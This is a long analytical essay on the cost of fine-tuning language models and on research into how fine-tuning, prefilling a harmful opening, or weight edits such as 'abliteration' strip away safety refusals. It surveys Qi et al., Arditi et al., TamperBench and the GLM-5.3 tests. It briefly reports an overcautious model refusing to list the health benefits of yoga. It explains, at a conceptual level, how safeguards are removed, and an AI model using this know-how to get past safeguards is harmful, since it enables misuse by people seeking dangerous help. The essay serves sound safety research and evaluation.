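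Even so, computation accounts for only a small part of the price of fine-tuning the largest models. At the speed assumed above, a LoRA pass over 10 million tokens with Kimi K3.1 Pro would use about $10 of GPU time, but Tinker charges $320. Every expert has to be in memory, even when the next token doesn't use it. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 5.6 terabytes and fills seventy H100s, which would cost more than $200 an hour to rent. Tinker can sell small jobs because many customers' adapters share one copy of the frozen weights. Full fine-tuning changes the weights, so customers can't share a copy. At 14 bytes per weight, it would need about 490 H100s, costing $1,450 an hour, plus engineers who can keep that many chips working together.

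For small models, renting a GPU directly can be even cheaper. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that one A100, an older Nvidia chip, can process 14 million tokens an hour when training an 8-billion-weight model with LoRA, which comes to 9 cents per million tokens at $1.30 an hour. Huynh's employer rents out GPUs, but the speed is plausible because it is about 40 per cent of the chip's theoretical maximum. Idle time reduces the saving, and Huynh puts the break-even point at 40 to 50 per cent use of the GPU, although these prices imply closer to 20 per cent. Either way, the sums are small. In one published case, four passes over 7,244 examples used about $25 of Tinker credit, including failed attempts.

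### Where the cheapness ends

Training examples can cost far more than training on them. If a law firm has a lawyer spend ten minutes checking each of 5,000 examples, the checking takes 833 hours and, at $100 an hour, costs about $83,000, while the training run might cost $5. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, trained on up to 30,000 examples of clinical note-taking, each with about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. One pass over all of them on Tinker would cost about $80 with Qwen3 8B, but few organisations could collect 30,000 suitable medical consultations for anywhere near that amount.

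A stronger model can write the examples instead, and reinforcement learning sometimes avoids the need for them. *Rec-R1* (2025) trained a language model to work with a recommendation system. The supervised version used examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and cost a total of $15.60. Reinforcement learning reached the same performance after 210 seconds on two A100 GPUs, for $0.48. But it relied on a score that the system could compute automatically, which a law firm assessing its contracts wouldn't have.

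Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute on harder problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2*N* operations per token for the forward pass that generates a reply, 2*N* for the one that computes the reference model's probability, and 6*N* for the training step, or 10*N* in total. With 10,000 problems, 32 replies to each and 1,000 tokens per reply, the 8-billion-weight model would need 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than fifty times the supervised run. The run would take more GPU time than this count implies, because a GPU generating text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

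DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, is the best-known large example. DeepSeek reported that it cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The $294,000 is consistent with the reported GPU time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating the supervised examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to about 147,000. DeepSeek's figures for the base model, V3, were 2.788 million GPU-hours and $5.576 million, or exactly $2 an hour. At that rate, 147,000 GPU-hours cost about $295,000.

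More than two-thirds of the money therefore went on R1-Zero, and the final run for R1 cost only about $82,000. Together they added about 5 per cent to the reported cost of V3, which is still cheap but far more than one part in 1.5 million.

Neither figure covers everything DeepSeek spent. The $294,000 leaves out salaries and preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-weight model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* argues that the V3 figure covers only GPU time for the pretraining run, and that the company's total spending on hardware is well above $500 million. These omissions matter less to somebody fine-tuning V3 than to somebody estimating what a rival would have to spend to build a similar model, because DeepSeek has already paid for the failed experiments and released the model's weights for free.

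### Measured gains

Some of the clearest measurements of how much fine-tuning improves a model come from medicine. Google made MedGemma 27B by further training Gemma 3, a general open-weight model with 27 billion weights, on medical material. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren et al., 2025) compares the two on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Gemma 3 scored 74.9 per cent and MedGemma scored 87.7. DeepSeek-R1, which is about 25 times larger, scored less than three points higher than MedGemma. However, MedGemma's training data included practice questions from the same collection, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the exam.

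In a second example, from mathematics, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on just 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, or about $20 at November 2026 prices. On the thirty problems of a 2024 American competition, the base model solved eight and the tuned model fifteen, or seventeen when software also forced it to reason longer. OpenAI's o1-preview, a general reasoning model, averaged about thirteen. The test is small, but the gain is too large to dismiss as luck, and tuning also raised the score on 500 easier problems from 84 to 93 per cent.

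The tuned model lost that advantage within three months, when Alibaba released Qwen3 32B, a general model of the same size that scored 81 per cent on the competition against the tuned model's 57. Anyone who specialises a model risks being overtaken by the next general release, and may have to repeat the work on a new base.

Specialised training sometimes fails to beat a good prompt. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared medical models with the general models they came from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. Earlier comparisons had often used a prompt that suited the medical model. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models did better than their bases in 12.1 per cent of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2 per cent. The rest were ties. Most of these models came from small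 teams adapting older bases, so the result doesn't contradict MedGemma. But it suggests that a better prompt alone would have produced some of the published gains from medical training.

### Drawing out ability and adding knowledge

Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's score in competition mathematics by training it on 1,000 examples, which probably taught it very little mathematics. They had picked the examples from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7, and the model solved sixteen of the thirty problems instead of fifteen. If the gain had come from new mathematical knowledge, 59 times as much material should have helped more. More likely, the base model already knew most of what it needed but seldom used it in long, careful reasoning.

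A model needs little training to learn habits like this because every example pushes the weights in a similar direction. A thousand worked solutions on different subjects all make the model more likely to check its steps. Facts don't reinforce each other in this way, so learning one customer's telephone number doesn't help the model guess the next, and each ten-digit number contains about 33 bits of information.

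Thinking Machines Lab estimates that rewards in reinforcement learning carry one bit of information per reply. At that rate, the rewards for R1-Zero's 5.3 million replies held less than a megabyte, which seems too little to teach the model much new mathematics.

Training a model with only a small amount of feedback doesn't prove that it already had the ability. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, played 4.9 million games against itself, each with a single winner, and became stronger than any human Go player. Its training method extracted more information from each game than R1-Zero's did from each reply, but almost everything it learned came from computation and the rules of Go.

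A more direct test is to let the original model try many times. If it sometimes solves a problem, training may only have made the right answer more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the originals when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that a small model trained for much longer than usual solved some tasks where the original had failed at every attempt. Both results may well be right. Short runs mostly make existing abilities more reliable, and long ones can build new abilities, at a cost closer to R1-Zero's.

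New facts are harder to add, as Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) showed in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*. They took 265 articles and books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, and tested Llama 3 8B with multiple-choice questions about them. The model scored 39.5 per cent before training and 38.2 per cent after training on the texts. The researchers then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens of discussion about the people, places and ideas in the texts, 350 times the length of the originals. Training on this discussion raised the score to 56.2 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for GPT-4 without access to the texts.

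Fine-tuning can add knowledge, but the training text needs to present each fact in many forms. By the 6*ND* rule, a single pass over the synthetic text costs about $54, and writing it with GPT-4 would have cost far more. Retrieval, in which software searched the texts for relevant passages and put them in the prompt, did slightly better without fine-tuning, scoring 60.4 per cent. Combining the two gave 62.6 per cent.

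Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it has already learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested which facts a model could already state correctly, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of those facts and new ones. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer.

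Retrieval is usually a better way than fine-tuning to give a chatbot a firm's price list, and it makes the list much easier to update. Fine-tuning suits changes in how a model uses what it has already learned, such as its format, its tone or how readily it answers. A model that refuses a dangerous question may well have learned the answer in pretraining, in which case removing the refusal requires no new knowledge.

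## Why a little training removes refusals, and how completely

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University and several colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the company's main chat models, on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model had refused almost every harmful request in their test set before the training, but complied with most of them afterwards. Their paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reports the same weakness in Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

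Both models are now obsolete, but the result still needs explaining. The harmful answers presumably came from what the models had already learned. It is less clear why ten examples could override safety training, which typically uses thousands. Researchers have since looked for the reason in the opening words of a reply, the network's internal activity, a small share of its weights, and the large amount of pretraining.

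### The opening words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that the chat version of Llama 2 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96 per cent of 330 harmful requests. A chat version of Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 97 per cent of the time. These phrases strongly affect the rest of the reply. The researchers took the pretrained versions of both models, which had received no safety training, and made their replies start with a refusal phrase. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4 per cent to between 1.0 and 14.1 per cent.

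Pretraining text contains many examples of people saying "I cannot" and then not doing what was asked, so a pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore succeed by making a refusal phrase likely at the start of a reply, while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

When a model is trained to refuse, gradient descent tends to change the opening of its replies most. Suppose a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal 20 tokens long. The pretrained model gives the first token a probability of only 0.02, because it would usually have started to answer. It gives each of the other 19 a probability of 0.95, because they follow naturally once the refusal has begun. The first token then accounts for 3.91 of a total loss of 4.89. The slope of the loss with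 respect to the first token's score is −0.98, against −0.05 for each later token, so training pushes much harder on the first token than on any other. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues more generally, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, that the gradients at later positions are small if a model reliably continues a reply in the way it began.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can also change only the opening of a reply. The exact solution given earlier multiplies each reply's probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescales. If the reward depends only on whether the reply opens with a refusal, all replies with the same opening get the same factor, so the probabilities of what follows that opening don't change. A reward that also depended on later text would change them. But a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful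 opening during training, as Qi and colleagues point out, so it is seldom rewarded for recovering from one. Supervised training seldom teaches this recovery either, because people hardly ever write example replies that start to help with a crime and then refuse.

Qi and colleagues found the pattern in finished models too. They measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its pretrained version at each token of a set of harmful answers. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later. When they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time, up from almost never.

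The same imbalance between the opening of an answer and the rest of it affects fine-tuning on harmful answers. A chat model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so the loss and the gradients are largest there, and it already predicts the rest of the answer fairly well. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B this way, the share of harmful replies on their test requests rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates to the weights, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens.

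This is good evidence for two families of small models from 2023 and 2024. Later models may differ, although *ShallowDefend* (2026), which cites Qi and colleagues, still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Safety training doesn't have to be shallow, however. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to consider safety as part of that thinking. On safety requests, the KL divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer, while on general requests it stayed low. This measures how deep the change goes, but a deep change could still be easy to train away. DeepSeek-R1 also writes out its reasoning, yet *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that fine-tuning stripped its guardrails while preserving the quality of its replies.

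### The network's internal activity

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and found in each model one direction that largely controlled whether it refused. A network represents each token of text as a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers in turn. A direction is a fixed combination of the numbers, and the network's activity along it can be strong or weak at any moment.

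When they erased the direction from the model's activity, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The first test suggests that refusal needs this direction and the second that the direction is enough to cause refusal, neither of which a correlation would have shown.

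Arditi and colleagues also made the erasure permanent by editing the weights directly, without any training. The edit is mathematically simple enough that even the smallest LoRA correction can express it. This helps explain why low-rank fine-tuning can remove refusals, though it doesn't show that fine-tuning removes them in the same way.

The edit worked better on some models than on others. On 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied in 75 to 84 per cent of cases. The edited Llama 2 models complied in 61 to 80 per cent, but only 4 to 23 per cent when the conversation began with Meta's standard safety instructions, so they had evidently kept some capacity to refuse. Further tests in the paper suggest that the wording of the instructions doesn't fully explain the difference, and the two families may treat such instructions differently.

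Later research complicates this account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals because a request was unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each type had its own direction, and the safety types resembled one another more than the rest. Yet pushing the model's activity along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off, with fewer unsafe answers but more needless refusals. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the types share, plus others that mostly affect how the model words its refusal. Erasing one direction left some components of refusal in place.

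*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two more complications. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that a model can have families of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the signal that a request is harmful from the signal to refuse it. Some prompts suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact, so the model answered requests it still represented as harmful. "A single direction" therefore seems to describe well how easily someone can control refusal, but it leaves out much of what the network does when it refuses.

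### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei and colleagues searched Llama 2 chat models for weights that mattered to safety but not to general usefulness. They found that these made up about 3 per cent of the total, and that disabling them removed most of the refusals with little damage to the models' other abilities.

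If those weights contained the safeguard, freezing them during fine-tuning should protect it. Wei and colleagues tried this, and a small amount of fine-tuning still broke the refusals. This is probably because each layer adds its output to a running total, so the strength of a refusal signal depends on the sum of many contributions. If a frozen layer contributes 3 to the signal, another layer can learn to contribute −3. Localisation in the weights explains why a small edit can delete refusals, but it doesn't explain how fine-tuning removes them, and it gives developers no obvious part of the network to lock.

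### Reversion towards pretrained behaviour

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues start instead from the amount of training. They argue that almost any further training tends to move a post-trained model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity. They treat a trained model as a compressed version of its data. When it is trained on new data, it compresses the old data less well. In their theory, compression worsens more for the smaller of the old datasets, by a factor of roughly the ratio of their sizes. For the Olmo 3 model described earlier, the ratio of pretraining to post-training data is about 130 to 1.

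The theorem depends on idealised assumptions about how data and models are structured, so the experiments are stronger evidence. In one set, Ji and colleagues trained models in a desired behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers, and then trained them on the opposite. The models with the most training in the desired behaviour lost it fastest at first. The decline then slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

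Ordinary gradient descent would produce some of the fast initial fall whatever the model had learned first, because the slope of the loss is steeper when a model is confidently wrong. A model that gives positive reviews a probability of 0.99 will get larger updates from a negative example than one that gives them 0.6. The fast fall therefore doesn't by itself show a pull towards pretraining. The slowing near pretrained behaviour is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence for elasticity.

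Harmful fine-tuning also leaves a model different from its pretrained version. In tests by Qi and colleagues, pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of requests, and the chat version reached 87.9 per cent after six updates. If the chat model had merely reverted to its pretrained behaviour, its rate should have been nearer 68.6 per cent. The pretrained model probably failed some requests because it is bad at following instructions in general. Any reversion was very selective, because the fine-tuned chat model lost its refusals but kept the ability to follow instructions that it gained in post-training. That makes it more useful to a criminal than either the pretrained model or the original chat model.

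### Where the explanations agree and compete

All four explanations imply that safety training makes a small change to a model that can still answer the requests it refuses. Two of them may describe the same mechanism. The refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues found is present before the reply begins, so it could be what makes "I cannot" the likely first words. A small change to that signal would then change the opening, which would largely determine the rest of the reply.

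These explanations imply different ways to make refusals last. If the weakness is in the opening words, developers should train models to refuse from the middle of an answer as well as from the start. If refusal depends on one internal signal, they should make it depend on many. If the cause is the imbalance of data, neither change will help much unless safety takes up a far larger share of training, perhaps from pretraining onwards. Nobody has run an experiment that settles which explanation is right. For fine-tuning on harmful examples, the evidence for weakness in the opening words seems the most direct, because Qi and colleagues tracked the change update by update. Elasticity, the data-imbalance explanation, is more useful when the new data is harmless, since nothing in that data favours a dangerous answer.

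### The worst case for 21 models

Most of these studies tested a few models with one or two kinds of tampering, so it is hard to know how general the weakness is, or whether a model that resisted was robust or just poorly tested. Fine-tuning is sensitive to settings such as the step size, and a bad choice can preserve refusals that a better one would have removed. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by searching for the worst-case settings.

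The study tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Some of the models had only been through pretraining, others were chat models, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B with extra defences. Two kinds of tampering trained the model on harmless material, six trained it on harmful material in various forms, and one disturbed its internal activity while it ran. The software tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and tampering, for 7,560 attempts in all.

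An automatic grader then scored each altered model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the reply complied and how specific and convincing it was. The study reports the highest score for each pairing among attempts in which the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that began at 50 per cent, for example, had to stay at 45 per cent or above.

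All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The added defences made little difference.

The cap matters because some fine-tuning badly damages a model's abilities while removing its refusals. Without the cap, the attempt that produced the highest harmfulness score for Qwen3 8B under full fine-tuning cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59 per cent to 18. The test offers up to ten answers to a question, so 18 per cent isn't far above guessing. Such a model will agree to almost anything but can't be relied on to get it right, so counting it as a success would exaggerate the danger. Relaxing the cap from 10 to 20 per cent raised the harmfulness scores, most noticeably for Qwen3 0.6B and 4B.

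The cap is slightly imprecise because Hossain and colleagues measured ability on 560 questions, which leaves a standard error of about 2 percentage points on a score near 50 per cent. The most harmful of 40 attempts will therefore sometimes be one that met the cap by chance. This may have inflated a few scores slightly, but it can't account for a result that was the same for every model. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 per cent, its scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least 10 per cent in 79 to 89 per cent of cases.

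The harmful kinds of tampering differed only slightly in effect. The most effective method overall, a specialised form of harmful fine-tuning, averaged 0.84 across the models and produced the highest score for 14 of them. Plain full fine-tuning on harmful material averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. Disturbing the internal activity had less effect on the larger models. Fine-tuning on harmless material also raised the scores, but by smaller amounts.

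Whether post-training made a model harder to tamper with varied by model family. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 models generally scored lower for harmfulness than their pretrained versions. The post-trained Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76 over the malicious kinds of tampering, against 0.84 for the pretrained model, partly because it refused more and partly because its harmful answers were lower in quality. The Llama 3 chat models scored higher than their pretrained versions, mainly because they gave better answers, while refusal rates were about the same. A model can therefore score higher for harmfulness because it is more competent, even if it refuses just as often.

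Starting scores also varied. The grader gave Mistral 7B's chat version 0.64 before anyone had tampered with it, so its final 0.90 is better evidence of weak initial training than of fragile safeguards.

All of these models are small by 2026 standards. Hossain and colleagues ran a shorter search on two larger ones. Under harmful LoRA training, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3 8B, and the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion one. After the specialised fine-tuning that had worked best on the small models, Qwen3 32B scored 0.88, against 0.89 for Qwen3 8B. With one kind of tampering tested on the larger Llama model and two on the larger Qwen model, these results are too few to show that refusals get weaker as models grow, but they do count against the idea that size alone protects models.

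Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the paper's authors, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the weakness may extend beyond open-weight models, which she called "essential to AI research and accountability". The 2023 experiment used a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and *Illusory Safety* counts GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku among the models that lost their guardrails through fine-tuning. But the company behind a closed model still controls who can fine-tune it and who can use the result.

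### Willingness and ability

A model that answers every harmful request may still answer most of them wrongly. The TamperBench score only partly allows for this, because a grader can mark an answer as specific and convincing without knowing whether it would work. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure willingness and ability separately and then combine them:

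$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance rate} \times \text{accuracy}$$

Compliance is how readily the model answers open-ended dangerous questions. Accuracy is its score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, which stands in for real dangerous ability. The safety gap is the difference in compliance times accuracy before and after somebody removes the safeguards.

Two hypothetical models each comply with 5 per cent of dangerous questions before tampering and 95 per cent afterwards. The smaller one gets 40 per cent of the knowledge questions right, so its effective capability rises from 0.02 to 0.38, a gap of 0.36. The larger one gets 75 per cent right, so its effective capability rises from about 0.04 to 0.71, a gap of about 0.67. The tampering was equally successful on both, but the larger model's gap is nearly twice as big because it gets more of the knowledge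 questions right.

Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested five sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion weights, and five of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion, on questions about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The gap between the dangerous ability the released models showed and what they could do without refusals widened as the models grew. Testing only the released versions would therefore have understated the risk most for the largest models, where the risk was greatest. When the paper appeared, the researchers could find no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous ability with the safeguards removed.

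The measure is crude, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model that knows nothing would score 0.25 if it complied with every request and guessed at random on four-option questions. Multiplying two averages also ignores whether the model complies on the same subjects it knows about. Most importantly, picking the right answer from a list doesn't show that a model could guide somebody through months of laboratory work. The increase in scores with model size is more believable than any particular score, since larger models are better at nearly everything and there is no reason for dangerous subjects to be an exception.

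### GLM-5.3

The same concern now applies to models roughly a hundred times larger than the biggest of the 21 in TamperBench. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has 753 billion weights. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests.

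The most thorough of these techniques was a direct edit to the weights, of the kind Arditi and colleagues had described, with no fine-tuning or training on harmful answers. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test the original model refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests, while the edited one refused between 2 and 12 per cent. The edited model's score on science questions didn't drop. The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200.

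That is far more than the 20 cents spent in the 2023 experiment, which used a small amount of training on a service that already had the model running. The amount is still trivial next to the cost of building GLM-5.3. The test also shows that a good refusal rate on release day is very weak evidence of how a model will behave once other people have its weights.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Fasano and colleagues write that Zhipu released the model "without meaningful safeguards", which seems too strong, because the model refused nine in ten harmful requests before an edit removed its safeguards. Zhipu says that after launching the model, it held the weights back for two weeks to finish its safety work. The basic finding doesn't depend much on trusting Anthropic, because modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online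 within days of the release.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 was dangerous but far from reliable. It built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, succeeded in 56 per cent. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time. Removing refusals makes a model willing to try such tasks, but does not raise the success rate of a model that was already trying. A 12 per cent success rate may still be enough for someone who can run a model repeatedly, if failed attempts cost little.

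The edit may also have done damage that science questions don't detect. *what does abliteration actually cost*, an undated forum post, examined a version of Qwen3.5 27B altered in a similar way ("abliteration" is the common term for this kind of edit). The loss varied from test to test and was most noticeable on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The post suggests that the edit may have made the model more agreeable in general, and so more inclined to give the popular answer. This is a guess about one model, and the person who made the edit had called it crude. If it holds more widely, models without refusals would also be somewhat more likely to repeat common mistakes.

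## How harmless or narrow training weakens safeguards

Many people weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. A school might train a model on arithmetic problems to make a better tutor, only for it to answer harmful requests the original would have declined, even though the data contained nothing about weapons or fraud. In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues also found that training on ordinary instructions with ordinary answers removed some of the refusals of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2.

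The damage depends heavily on the task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, took the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B and gave it safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals. They then used LoRA to teach it one of three skills and sent it harmful requests from three test sets. Another model judged 66.0 per cent of the replies unsafe after training on 5,000 school mathematics problems and 46.4 per cent after 10,000 programming examples, but only 6.2 per cent after 5,000 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.

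In a second set of runs, a tenth of the training data was harmful, and the unsafe share was 76.7 per cent for mathematics, 86.9 per cent for programming and 78.3 per cent for film reviews. So the harmless mathematics problems alone caused most of the increase in the unsafe share in the mathematics runs, while the harmful tenth caused nearly all of it in the film-review runs.

A developer's own safety training may hold up better than the single round that researchers ran themselves in the earlier study. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of mathematics problems, the same judge and LoRA, but started from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning raised the model's mathematics score from 46 to 68 per cent, but its share of harmful replies rose only from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent. The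 comparison is rough because the two studies used different test requests, but the gap between 66 per cent harmful replies in the earlier study and 7 per cent in this one is hard to explain without the difference in original safety training.

General instruction data seems to weaken safeguards in commercial models more than mathematics data does. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two popular collections of everyday requests and answers, from which anything related to safety had been removed. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, harmfulness fell, which they took as a sign that OpenAI had built safety measures into it.

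### Which examples do the damage

Fraser and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the training process. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions from both collections, then trained it on its own answers. This did far less harm than training on the human-written answers, so rounding the weights and adding LoRA corrections can't be the main cause. The harm came mainly from training on answers that differed from what the model would have written.

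A reply to which the model already assigns a high probability produces small gradients, so the size of an example's gradient might predict how much it damages the model's safeguards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, using Dolly, one of the collections Fraser and colleagues had used. Before training, the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 2.1 per cent of harmful requests. This rose to 18.4 per cent after training on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent after training on 3,000 random examples, and 5.8 per cent after training on 3,000 examples with moderate gradients.

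The large-gradient examples also moved the model's output probabilities closer to those of its pretrained version and further from those of the original chat model, as the elasticity account predicts. Many of these examples required short answers from a model that usually gave long ones, and Bach and colleagues suggest that this format mismatch causes the harm. But Alssum and colleagues' film-review task also required very short answers, and it did the least harm of the three.

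The direction of an example's gradient may matter more than its size. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated whether one training step on each example would push the weights towards a deliberately unsafe version of the model or towards a version with extra safety training, and ranked the examples accordingly. They then trained Qwen3 8B on 1,000 examples from the unsafe end of the ranking, and separately on 1,000 from the other end. All the examples came from the Dolly dataset and none was harmful. The first model gave unsafe answers to 71 per cent of harmful requests, and the second to 2.6 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 80 and 5 per cent. A ranking calculated with the Llama model also separated riskier from safer examples for the Qwen model, so the risk seems to depend partly on the examples and not only on the model.

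Wang and colleagues chose a step size to produce strong damage, so the 71 per cent figure does not predict the effect of an ordinary fine-tuning job. The spread between the groups is more useful. They also tried a 2025 method that looks for examples with outlying gradients, but it failed to rank the groups correctly in any of six settings.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that a few bad examples are responsible for weakened safeguards. In its experiments, training on only 100 harmless examples raised models' attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer) from near zero to as much as 85.7 per cent. It made little difference whether the examples' gradients conflicted strongly with safety training, hardly conflicted with it, or the examples were chosen at random.

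This is difficult to reconcile with Wang and colleagues, who found groups of 1,000 harmless examples that left refusals almost intact in three models. Guo and colleagues' ranking may have failed to pick out the dangerous examples. They had also done their own safety training on the models whose internals they studied, as in *Unforgotten Safety*, and this may have made the models' safeguards unusually easy to break.

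The researchers converted the model's activity at each layer into scores for possible first words. After the harmless training, the scores for refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase cut the attack success rate by 50 per cent without changing the weights. So the model still had a signal to refuse, but other signals outweighed it near the output.

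### Why an unrelated update should miss

None of this explains why training on mathematics affects refusals, when the editing and pruning experiments suggest that refusal depends on only a small part of what the weights can express. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why training on an unrelated subject changes that part. The theory uses the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to small changes in its weights.

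If δ is the list of changes to the weights and *F* is the Fisher matrix, then for small changes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

Each entry of *F* corresponds to a pair of weights. It is the product of the slopes of an answer's log-probability with respect to the two weights, averaged over the answers the model gives.

The one-weight toy model, which outputs yes with probability *p*, has a Fisher matrix with a single entry, *p*(1 − *p*). At *w* = 0 this is 0.25. The first training step moved *w* by 0.5, so the formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.5², or 0.031, which matches the exact figure to three decimal places.

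When a model has many weights, some combinations of changes matter far more than others. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two directions with sensitivities of 9 and 1. A move of the same length has nine times the effect along the more sensitive direction. Any Fisher matrix breaks down into separate directions like these (its eigenvectors), each with its own sensitivity (its eigenvalue).

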